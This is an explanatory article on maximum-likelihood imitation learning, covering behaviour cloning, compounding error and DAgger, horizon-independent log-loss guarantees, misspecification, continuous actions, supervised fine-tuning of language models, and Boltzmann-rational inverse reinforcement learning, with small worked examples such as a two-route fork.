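# Maximum-likelihood imitation learning and the assumption that a reward function explains human actions

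## What are imitation learning and a Markov decision process?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. Each recording, called a demonstration, contains the situations that came up and the action the demonstrator took in each. The demonstrator is usually a person but sometimes another program. The learner produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the demonstrator as proficient, while *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) allows for a demonstrator with no special skill.

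Maximum-likelihood imitation learning adjusts a model's parameters to make a person's recorded actions as probable as possible. One version fits the person's choices directly. Another fits a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and assumes the person was trying to get a high score.

The usual alternative to learning from demonstrations is reinforcement learning, where a designer writes the reward function and the system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Writing the function is easy for a maze, since subtracting one point per step gives the shortest way out the best score. It is much harder for driving, where a driver has to balance speed, comfort and the distance to the car in front. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave driving as a task where it may be difficult to write down exactly how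 to make these trade-offs. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and found several recurring faults. This is evidence that good reward functions are hard to write, but it doesn't show that writing one is impossible.

Demonstrations are attractive mainly because a person can show good driving without being able to score it. They also spare the learner a long search, since reinforcement learning may need thousands or millions of trial steps. But they cost money to collect. In teleoperation, the common method for robots, a person uses controls to move the robot through a task, such as folding a shirt, while a computer logs the robot's state and the camera images (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). Every hour of data takes an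 hour of a robot's and an operator's time, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the data ends up useful. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks holds just 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

The early landmark in imitation learning is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its first version used no human driving data. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau reported training the network on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the correct steering direction, after which it drove the van along a 400-metre path at half a metre per second. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), he instead trained the network to predict a person's steering from the camera image. Training took about five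 minutes, and the van then drove at up to 20 miles per hour. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings never showed how to get back there. Pomerleau therefore made 14 more images from each one by shifting it sideways in software, and corrected the steering to match. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) traces the field from ALVINN through robot motion to AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a human master and whose policy network was first trained on human demonstrations. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) trace the growth of robot datasets from about 130,000 episodes for one early model, RT-1, to tens of thousands of hours. Developers of these models still use supervised fine-tuning on the target robot by default, and now use reinforcement learning as well. Language-model developers also use supervised fine-tuning, training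 a model to give high probability to written example answers, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this is an imitation-learning problem.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of a task that requires a series of decisions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives a small example. An agent is in one of two *states*, A (firm ground) or B (sand, with food). In either state it has two *actions*, move and stay. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state. If the agent tries to move from A, it reaches B with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips and remains in A. If it tries to stay in A, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise slides into B. If it chooses to stay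 in B, it always remains there. The *reward function* gives 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else.

The *horizon* is the number of steps in one attempt at the task, and the *value* of a policy is the expected total reward that it obtains. If the horizon is three steps and the agent starts in A with the policy "move when in A, stay when in B", it earns nothing in the first step. It is in B at the second step with probability 0.8 and at the third with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the policy's value is 0.8 + 0.96 = 1.76. An agent that always stays put reaches B only if it slides there by accident, so the value of that policy is 0.1 + 0.19 = 0.29.

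Many authors add a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. For a policy π and a horizon of H steps, the value is then

V(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂) + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r(s_H, a_H) ],

where s and a are the state and action at each step, r is the reward function, and E is the average over everything that chance might do. With γ = 0.9 the first policy's value drops from 1.76 to about 1.50. A task with no fixed end needs γ below 1, because otherwise the total could grow without limit. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10.

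Gavenski and colleagues assume that someone learning from demonstrations cannot access the Markov decision process's reward function or discount factor, because the demonstrations contain only states and actions.

A Markov decision process assumes the *Markov property*, which means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction. Santana gives the example of a grid in which an agent in one cell moves to one of three neighbouring cells with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The property holds because these probabilities are the same however the agent reached the cell.

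The Markov assumption fails when the agent sees only part of what matters. Suppose a driving system receives one camera image at a time, and a cyclist passes behind a parked van. The current image looks the same as one of an empty street, but a cyclist is much more likely to appear in the next second, and only the earlier images show that the cyclist is there. A common fix is to count the last few images as part of the state, or to use a network that carries a summary of the past. Designers often skip this step, and most of the robot models that Kadam and Parsa survey act on the current observation alone. This is partly because long histories take a lot of computation to process, and partly because a policy trained on them can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action.

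The Markov property describes how the task responds to actions. A separate assumption is that a person's choices also depend only on the current state. This can be false even in a Markov task, because a person may remember the last attempt and choose differently as a result.

Text generation can also be described as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition is deterministic because the new token is always added to the end. Any reward usually comes once, when the answer is complete. Joshi and colleagues find it more useful to treat the whole answer as a single action, which makes the task an MDP with a horizon of one.

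### Likelihood and log loss

Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads, tails, heads. If its chance of heads is p, the probability of that sequence is p × p × (1 − p) × p, or p³(1 − p). The *likelihood* is this probability as a function of p, with the tosses held fixed. Maximum-likelihood estimation means choosing the p that makes it largest.

| Chance of heads, p | Likelihood, p³(1 − p) | Total log loss |
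|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 2.77 |
| 0.75 | 0.105 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.073 | 2.62 |

The best-fitting value is the share of heads in the record, here 0.75, however many tosses there are. It may not be the true value, since a fair coin gives three heads in four tosses a quarter of the time.

The last column uses the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. An outcome to which the model gave probability 0.8 adds −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 to the total, and one to which it gave 0.2 adds −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61, so less likely outcomes add more. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, which is far easier to handle when the record has a million entries instead of four. A higher likelihood always means a lower log loss, so the same p is best by either measure. An outcome to which the model gave probability zero makes the total infinite, so maximum likelihood never selects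 a model that gives probability zero to something in the record unless every candidate does.

Maximum likelihood applies to policies as it does to coins, except that a policy has a probability for each action in each state instead of a single chance of heads. Given recorded pairs (s₁, a₁) to (s_m, a_m), the maximum-likelihood policy is the candidate π with the largest product π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_m | s_m), where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The same candidate has the smallest sum of −log π(aᵢ | sᵢ). Each recording contains the action but not its probability. If a driver at a crossroads had an 80 per cent chance of turning right and did so, the record contains only "right", and the learner can estimate the 80 per cent only from many recorded turns at that crossroads or from similar situations.

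### Three aims

People who fit models to demonstrations do not all want the same thing from them.

Some people use imitation learning to copy a person's policy, so that the copy takes each action as often as the person did. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as learning *how* the demonstrator does the task. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the demonstrated actions by supervised learning. Such a copy is useful in a traffic simulator, because real drivers sometimes brake late and a good test has to include that. The copy is generally not meant to outperform the person.

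Others want to learn the person's reward function, which represents why the person acts as they do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers this function from the person's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives two uses for it, acquiring a skill and finding out what a natural system is optimising. To choose actions, someone still has to compute a policy that scores well on the reward function. But if the surroundings change and the old actions may no longer work, they can compute a new policy from the same reward function.

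The remaining aim is to do the task as well as the person did. Joshi and colleagues write this as V(learner) ≥ V(demonstrator) − ε, where V is the value under the true reward function, which the learner never sees, and ε is a small allowance. Their example is a gold-medal solution to a mathematics olympiad problem. There are a vast number of complete and correct solutions, counting differences in method and wording, and any one of them wins the medal. A learner that writes one doesn't need to match how often a particular expert chooses induction or how that expert uses punctuation.

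An exact copy of a policy has the same value as the original in the same task, but different policies can also have the same value. Good performance also does not show that a learner has found the right reward function. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm tries to recover the expert's reward function in order to find a policy. They prove that this policy performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function.

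### The two-route example

A very small task is enough to distinguish these aims. A person heading to a goal immediately reaches a fork. The left and right routes are equally long, and both lead to the goal.

As an MDP, this has four states: the fork, the left path, the right path and the goal. At the fork, the actions are "left" and "right", and each always leads to the matching path. On either path, the only action is to walk on, which always leads to the goal. The horizon is two steps. The step that reaches the goal earns a reward of 1, the other step earns 0, and there is no discount. The Markov property holds because the walker's next state depends only on the current state and action.

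In ten recordings of this walk, the person goes left eight times and right twice. The recordings show these choices but not the person's reasons for them. A copy of the person's policy has to go left about as often as the person does. An inferred reward function has to account somehow for the person going left more often, even though the true rewards of the two routes are equal. A learner that only has to do as well as the person just needs to reach the goal.

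## How does maximum likelihood fit a policy to each demonstrated action?

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the state at each recorded step. This is the same as making whole demonstrations as probable as possible, as we can see by writing out the probability of one demonstration.

Suppose the demonstrator follows a policy π_θ, where θ stands for the adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The task starts in state s₁, the demonstrator picks action a₁, chance picks the next state s₂, and so on for H steps. The probability of the whole recording is

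P(s₁) × π_θ(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π_θ(a₂ | s₂) × … × π_θ(a_H | s_H).

The P factors give the chances of the starting state and of each transition, and they belong to the task. Only the π factors contain θ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(demonstration) = log P(s₁) + Σ log P(s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h) + Σ log π_θ(a_h | s_h).

The start and transition terms don't depend on θ, so they don't affect which θ is best. The learner can drop them and maximise the sum of log π_θ(a_h | s_h) over the recorded actions. With several demonstrations, it maximises the total of their sums.

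An engineer can therefore fit a driving policy without any model of how the car responds to the wheel. The order of the steps doesn't matter either, so engineers normally shuffle all the state-action pairs together and train on them as if they were unrelated examples. The drawback is that the objective doesn't measure what happens after an action.

In the two-route example, every factor except the probability of the choice at the fork equals 1. If p is the probability of going left, the likelihood of the ten recorded walks is p⁸(1 − p)², which is largest at p = 0.8. At that value, the walks have a probability of about 0.0067, about seven times their probability under an even split. The log loss is about 0.50 nats per choice (nats are the units when the logarithm is natural), against 0.69 for the even split. No value of p brings it below 0.50, because the person's choices vary. A policy that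 always goes left has an infinite log loss, because it gives probability zero to the two walks that went right.

### One gradient step

At a single fork, the learner can estimate the probability of each action by counting how often it was demonstrated. But a driver's camera almost never records the same image twice, so the learner needs a formula that generalizes to similar states. The usual choice is a *softmax* policy, which computes a score z_a for each action a and gives that action probability exp(z_a) divided by the sum of exp(z_b) over all available actions b.

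Training then uses gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the log loss. For a softmax policy, each step pushes the recorded action's score up in proportion to 1 − π(a | s) and pushes every other action's score down in proportion to that action's current probability. If the model already gives the recorded action a probability of 0.99, the scores barely change.

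In the fork example, both scores start at 0 and both probabilities at 0.5. Each of the eight left turns pushes the left score up by 0.5, and each of the two right turns pushes it down by 0.5. The average push is (8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5)/10 = 0.3 for left and −0.3 for right. With a step size of 1, the new scores are 0.3 and −0.3, which raises the probability of left to about 0.65 and lowers the log loss from 0.69 to 0.56. A second step raises the probability of left to 0.71. Training stops when it reaches 0.8, because the pushes then cancel out.

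In a larger model, the scores depend on shared parameters. In the simplest version, each state and action is described by a list of numerical features, φ(s, a), and the score is the sum of these features weighted by θ. The gradient of the log-likelihood for one recorded step is φ of the action taken minus the average φ under the current policy. The log loss of this model is convex, so gradient descent with suitable steps approaches the best fit. A deep network also learns its features, and gradient descent then has no such guarantee.

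### Small errors over many steps

A fitted policy will still be wrong sometimes, and in a task with many steps one error can lead to others. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed this and gave a bound on the resulting loss in performance that grows with the square of the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the problem to covariate shift, in which the learner trains on the states the demonstrator visits but its performance depends on the states it visits itself. Pomerleau had met the same problem with ALVINN, a driving system trained on a human driver who never drifted towards the edge of the road.

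The bound assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1. If the learner picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the demonstrator's states, its expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most H²ε. Suppose ε is 0.001, H is 100 steps, and mistakes are equally likely at every step. A mistake at step 1 can spoil all 100 steps, a mistake at step 2 can spoil 99, and so on. Adding these numbers and multiplying by 0.001 gives up to about 5 spoiled steps per attempt on average. If all the mistakes happen at step 1, the average can reach 10, which equals H²ε. A hundred unrelated predictions with the same error rate would contain 0.1 mistakes on average.

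Some tasks are this bad. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor has to use its last output as its next input. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes.

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to deal with this. It works as follows:

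1. The demonstrator does the task, and the learner fits a policy to the recording.
2. The learner's policy does the task, and the demonstrator labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there.
3. The learner adds these labelled states to the data, fits a new policy to everything collected so far, and goes back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the algorithm returns the policy that does best on validation. In early rounds, the demonstrator can also take some of the actions, because a poor policy may spend its time in states a better one would never reach.

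The guarantee for DAgger replaces H²ε with roughly uHε, where ε is now the error rate over the states collected during training and u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. On an open road, a driver can correct a small swerve within a few steps, so u is small and the excess cost grows only in proportion to H. Beside a cliff, u can be as large as H, which brings the guarantee back to roughly H²ε.

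Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human demonstrator and a track that floats in space. Plain behaviour cloning did not improve as they added more laps of demonstration, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from further back, so the data contained no examples of getting unstuck. DAgger's policies learned to get unstuck and covered about 3,000 units of stages that were 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The gain was much smaller in reading handwritten words letter by letter, where accuracy rose from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. In that task, the policy's predictions affect only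 one part of its input, the previous letter, so errors have less opportunity to build up.

DAgger needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training and can say what they would do in situations their own actions didn't lead to. For many datasets, the demonstrators are no longer available.

### Log loss instead of counted errors

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of the apparent worsening of plain behaviour cloning on longer tasks comes from counting wrong actions step by step. A learner that minimises log loss, as most people's already do, has a better guarantee.

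Their analysis compares whole attempts. Any policy, together with the task, gives a probability to every possible sequence of states and actions. The *squared Hellinger distance* between two such distributions P and Q is

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

where the sum runs over all possible sequences x. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no outcome in common. At the fork, the distance between the fitted policy and an even split is about 0.10.

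Let Π be the set of candidate policies, |Π| the number of them and n the number of demonstrations. If the demonstrator's policy is in Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ the maximum-likelihood policy satisfies

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

With a million candidates and δ = 0.01, log(|Π|/δ) is about 18.4. The bound is then 0.037 with a thousand demonstrations and 0.0037 with ten thousand. Squaring the number of candidates to a trillion less than doubles the bound. The horizon doesn't appear in the formula. Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, but Foster and colleagues also prove versions for infinite sets. For a softmax policy with d weights on fixed features, the bound is roughly d/n.

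If the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, the learner's value is at most 4R·D² below the demonstrator's. Here R is the largest total reward possible in one attempt. With R = 1, this bound is about 0.15 after a thousand demonstrations and 0.015 after ten thousand. The older bound, based on counting errors, has an additional factor of H.

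The factor disappears because the proof uses the chance that learner and demonstrator disagree *at least once* in an attempt. Until they first disagree, they are in the same states, so this chance is the same whether one follows the demonstrator and checks the learner or does the reverse. Moving from the demonstrator's states to the learner's caused the trouble in the older argument, but here it adds nothing to the bound. An attempt with a disagreement can lose at most R, however many mistakes follow. The H²ε bound remains correct for a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues add the result that log loss directly controls the chance of any disagreement in the whole attempt.

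The rewards and whether the demonstrator acts at random also affect how the shortfall changes with the horizon. In the table, C stands for log(|Π|/δ), and the formulas leave out constants and smaller terms. The policy uses the same parameters at every step.

| Demonstrator | Total reward at most 1 | Reward of up to 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | C/n; demonstrations needed do not grow with H | HC/n; demonstrations needed grow with H |
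| Stochastic, worst case | √(C/n); demonstrations needed do not grow with H | H√(C/n); demonstrations needed grow with H² |

If the policy has separate parameters for every step, C grows in proportion to H, so the dependence on H is quadratic again, even for a deterministic demonstrator with rewards at every step.

A stochastic demonstrator is harder to match because √(C/n) shrinks slowly. Halving it takes four times as many demonstrations, while halving C/n takes twice as many. √(C/n) is the worst case, and for a particular demonstrator the slow term is √(σ²C/n). The variance σ² is the average squared difference between the value the demonstrator can expect in a state and the value it can expect after the action it happens to pick, summed over all steps. Random choices therefore slow the learner down only when they affect the expected value. The walker at the fork is stochastic, but both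 routes lead to the same reward, so σ² is zero and the slow term vanishes.

These results also narrow the case for DAgger. Foster and colleagues construct a two-state task in which every method has a shortfall of at least about H/n, even if it can query the demonstrator and one mistake lowers the total reward by at most 1. Behaviour cloning with log loss already achieves this rate when the steps share parameters, so no querying method can guarantee a better rate across all such tasks. Querying can still help in particular cases. In one of their examples, which they call somewhat contrived, the demonstrator's first action is very complicated to predict, but any error in it is easy to repair at the next step. A learner that can ask about the repair needs only a few attempts, while one that works from recordings has to learn the complicated action.

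The racing and Mario results do not contradict this. The Mario policies were support vector machines, which minimise a different loss. The kart's controller was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image. The new guarantee requires a controller that can reproduce a person's steering exactly, and it seems unlikely that one this simple could.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction about horizons in two standard environments. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure learns to walk by controlling its joints. BeamRider is an Atari shooting game with nine possible actions. The demonstrators were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and the team made them deterministic by always taking the most probable action, or the average action in Walker2d. They then trained a new network of the same design on the recordings, for horizons from 50 to 500 steps, and rescaled the rewards so that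 the demonstrator always averaged 1. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the shortfall in Walker2d was about the same at every horizon. In BeamRider it shrank slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because a longer demonstration contains more examples. In a third task, steering a car around obstacles on a grid, it grew slightly.

The theory passes this test, but the test is an easy one because the learner has the same network design as the demonstrator. This guarantees *realizability*, the assumption that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates. Realizability isn't guaranteed when the demonstrator is a human driver, because nobody can give a learner the same design as a person.

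Besides realizability, the result needs independent demonstrations and a set of candidates that isn't too rich for the number of demonstrations. It doesn't need perfect optimisation, because if training stops a little short of the lowest log loss, the shortfall grows by a matching amount without a factor of H. Minimising the number of errors does just as well as log loss when the demonstrator and all the candidates are deterministic and one candidate fits the record perfectly. But if the learner only gets close to the lowest error count, the factor of H can return. Foster and colleagues suggest that the greatest advantage of log loss may be that it also works for stochastic policies and is far more practical to implement.

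### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

Realizability fails easily, for example when a human driver hears a siren that the camera doesn't record or remembers a cyclist now hidden behind a van. A small network may also be unable to represent a complicated policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues studied log loss under such misspecification in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025).

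At best, a learner can then come close to the best candidate. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore study the approximation factor, which is the learner's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator divided by the best candidate's, once there is enough data for sampling error to be negligible. For log loss, this factor can grow in proportion to the horizon, and more demonstrations don't prevent this.

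Maximum likelihood can select the policy that is farther from the demonstrator, as an invented example shows. Policy A copies the demonstrator perfectly except from one starting position in a thousand. From there, it gives each recorded action a tenth of the demonstrator's probability for all 500 steps. Policy B is slightly wrong at every step of every attempt, which adds 0.002 nats per step to its log loss. On average, A's errors add 0.001 × 500 × ln 10 ≈ 1.15 nats per attempt to its log loss, while B's add 500 × 0.002 = 1 nat. Maximum likelihood therefore selects B, even though A's squared distance from the demonstrator is at most 0.002 and B's is about 0.44 if its errors are independent.

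In the extreme case, a nearly perfect policy gives probability zero to an action the demonstrator occasionally takes, and maximum likelihood rules that policy out if the action appears even once in the record. Foster and colleagues have a guarantee under misspecification that does not depend on the horizon, but they measure the gap by the χ²-divergence, which can be infinite even when the Hellinger distance is tiny.

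Rohatgi and colleagues then found that the demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the problem. The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, compares candidate policies in pairs by the ratio of the probabilities they give to an entire demonstration. The transition terms cancel in this ratio, so the method doesn't require them. It then passes the ratio through a function bounded between −1 and 1, so a few rare demonstrations cannot decide the result. The estimator's approximation factor is a constant, but it has to search for the policy that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large models.

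Repairs to log loss only partly solve the problem. If the learner can see the probabilities the demonstrator assigned to its actions, as when a small language model learns from a large one, mixing these into the objective prevents infinite losses, but the factor then grows roughly in proportion to H. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid this growth. Their proof uses a task in which the best candidate's error is exponentially small, so it doesn't show how much the limit matters when that error is larger.

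Other algorithms face a computational limit. For softmax policies with fixed features, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no algorithm can guarantee a constant factor, or even one that grows like log H, in a reasonable (polynomial) time. With only two actions, an algorithm can reduce the factor to about H/K for any fixed K, but the computing time rises with K. These worst-case results don't show that a typical robot or language model makes errors this large, but they do mean that the favourable guarantee depends on an assumption that is rarely exactly true.

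### Continuous actions

The guarantee also depends on the learner being able to reproduce actions exactly. A program can learn to press the same button as the demonstrator, but not to turn a steering wheel by exactly 3.172 degrees. Two deterministic policies that always differ by a thousandth of a degree have the maximum possible Hellinger distance between them.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can compound exponentially. An error that grows by 10 per cent per step, for example, is about 14,000 times larger after 100 steps and 190 million times larger after 200. This can happen even in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both when the system runs on its own and when the demonstrator controls it. The theorem covers demonstrators and learners that are deterministic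 and smooth (a small change of state produces only a small change of action), and it still holds if the learner adds random noise of a fixed size. It applies to every method that learns only from the recordings.

The proof involves two possible machines, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps their own machine steady but would destabilise the other, and the recordings aren't enough to tell which machine the learner has. Doing nothing would keep both machines steady but would copy the demonstrator poorly. Any smooth policy that copies the actions well will destabilise one of the two. A learner with information about how its machine responds could avoid this, but that information is in the transition probabilities, which drop out of the likelihood.

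In a simulation of one such system, a policy trained by behaviour cloning with squared error went badly off course. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, especially when it committed to four or eight actions at a time (action chunking). In the end, though, sending the system random commands or none at all worked better than every learned policy. The theorem doesn't apply to the diffusion policy, because its randomness varies with the state, or to a chunked policy, because it doesn't choose each action from the current state alone.

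Varied data can also limit compounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for plain behaviour cloning when the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states and the demonstrator's control is stabilising. Pomerleau's sideways-shifted road images were an early attempt to get this kind of spread. Without such spread, if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

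The Walker2d agent also had continuous actions, but its shortfall did not grow with the horizon. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that hard systems exist; Walker2d need not be one of them. Good results in one simulator are therefore weak evidence about performance on a different robot.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is behaviour cloning with tokens as actions. The prompt is the starting state, so its probability belongs to the P(s₁) term and drops out. The transitions are deterministic, so each has probability 1. Training therefore maximises the sum of log π_θ(token | prompt and earlier tokens) over the tokens of the written answer. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the whole answer has probability 0.684 and a log loss of 0.38. Treating the entire answer as a single action, as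 Joshi and colleagues prefer, gives the same result. The gradient step is the same as in the fork example, except that the softmax runs over tens of thousands of tokens instead of two routes.

Foster and colleagues make the same identification for pre-training, where the model learns to predict each next token of ordinary text. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suggested that next-token prediction has a basic flaw, because each wrong token makes later ones more likely to be wrong. The guarantee is evidence against this as a general claim. If an answer earns 1 for being correct and 0 otherwise, its length affects the bound only by making the policy harder to learn. Foster and colleagues suspect that the observed errors come from difficulty in learning the policy, for example because of the network's design or training.

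Their own language experiment shows how much that exception can matter. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learned to close a string of open brackets in the correct order, and a second transformer of the same design learned from its outputs. This time the shortfall did increase with the number of brackets to produce. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex policy, and the demonstrator network's weights did grow with length. Weight size is only an indirect measure of complexity, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

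The result on continuous actions doesn't apply to fine-tuning, because tokens are discrete. Misspecification is still a concern, because a model of limited size may be unable to represent everyone who wrote the example answers. Their variety makes the demonstrator stochastic, but if all of their answers are correct and earn the same reward, σ² is zero, as it is for the walker at the fork. If realizability also holds, the shortfall shrinks at close to the fast rate of C/n.

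## How does maximum likelihood find a reward function that explains the actions?

Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning adjusts a reward function, whereas behaviour cloning adjusts a policy directly. A planning algorithm computes how likely a person who wanted that reward would be to take each action, and the learner changes the reward function to make the recorded actions more probable. Both methods minimise the same log loss, but in inverse reinforcement learning the reward function's parameters affect the action probabilities only through the planner.

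Learning a reward function can take less data than learning a policy directly. A driving policy has to cover every junction in a city, but a driver's choices at all of them may come from a few preferences about time, turns and types of road. A learner that estimates these preferences from some trips can predict routes through streets that weren't on any of those trips.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

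The planner computes the *action value* Q_θ(s, a), which is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the total reward the person can expect afterwards. Here θ stands for the parameters of the reward function. A perfectly rational person would always take the action with the highest value. Assuming this makes a bad statistical model, because a single recorded action with a slightly lower value would rule the model out.

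Most methods therefore use the *Boltzmann-rational model*, which assumes that the person picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

π_θ(a | s) = exp(Q_θ(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q_θ(s, b)/σ).

This is the softmax policy from behaviour cloning, with planned values as the scores. The number σ sets how noisy the choices are. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the person takes it 73 per cent of the time when σ is 1, 88 per cent when σ is 0.5, and almost always when σ is 0.1. At any noise level, the more value a mistake loses, the less often the person makes it.

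If the rewards and σ all double, every probability stays the same, so researchers can infer only the ratio of value to noise from the recordings. They usually fix σ in advance, and many write β for 1/σ.

### The fitting loop

Vroman (2014) describes the basic algorithm in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. She had published parts of it in 2011 with Michael Littman and other colleagues. The algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the parameters are the weights.

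1. Choose a random set of weights.
2. Solve the Markov decision process for the reward function that these weights define. This gives the value of every action in every state.
3. Convert the values into action probabilities with the Boltzmann formula, and add up the log probabilities of the recorded actions.
4. Compute how this sum would change with each weight, move the weights a small step in the direction that increases it, and go back to step 2.

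Vroman illustrates the loop on a grid of 25 squares, some of them puddles. The learner sees one path, a shortest route to the goal that avoids the puddles. The features record whether a square is ground, puddle or goal. The algorithm gives the goal the highest reward, because otherwise the person would probably have gone somewhere else. Many shortest paths exist, and the algorithm gives puddles a lower reward than ground to make the recorded path more probable than those that cross puddles. Under the fitted reward function, the whole path has a probability of about 0.17.

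Step 4 has a simple form in the version tested in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012). The gradient for one recorded action is

(Φ(s, a) − Σ_b π_θ(b | s) Φ(s, b)) / σ,

where Φ(s, a) is the total of each feature that the person can expect to meet after taking action a. Behaviour cloning with a softmax has the same gradient, except that its features describe only the current state and action.

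Suppose turning left at a junction leads to 10 miles of motorway and 2 traffic lights, while turning right leads to 4 miles and 9 lights. The model gives each turn a probability of one half, and the driver turns left. With σ = 1, the gradient is 10 − 7 = 3 for motorway miles and 2 − 5.5 = −3.5 for traffic lights. The learner therefore raises the weight on motorway miles and lowers that on lights, which changes its predictions at all other junctions too.

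The planner needs the transition probabilities, which describe where each action leads, to compute the action values. These probabilities dropped out of the likelihood in behaviour cloning, but here an error in them can cause an error in the inferred reward.

### A habit at the fork

At the fork where both routes have the same value under the true reward function, the person went left in eight of ten recordings. With that reward function, the Boltzmann-rational model predicts an even split at every noise level. A learner can explain the recordings better if its reward function can include a bonus for the left route.

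The learner raises the bonus until the predicted share of left turns matches the recorded 0.8. By the Boltzmann formula, the log of the ratio between two action probabilities equals the difference between the actions' values divided by σ. With σ = 1, the fitted bonus is therefore ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

This is more than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The person may have had a habit of going left, but the model can only represent a habit as a difference in value. The fitted probabilities are exactly those of behaviour cloning, so the likelihood can't show that anything is wrong.

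Ten walks are also too few to estimate the gap precisely. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from −0.2 to 2.9, which includes zero. A thousand walks in the same proportion would narrow it to between 1.2 and 1.5. The extra walks would establish that the person goes left more often, but not why.

The result depends on the learner's features. If the only feature is reaching the goal, every walk has the same total, so the gradient is zero whatever the weight. The learner then predicts an even split. It doesn't mistake the habit for a preference, but it also learns nothing about how much the person values the goal.

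### The origin in economics

Economists fitted reward functions to people's choices well before machine-learning researchers named the problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to McFadden's 1973 work on single choices, which Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987. This field is called dynamic discrete choice. Its typical subjects include workers choosing between job offers and doctors choosing treatments (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026).

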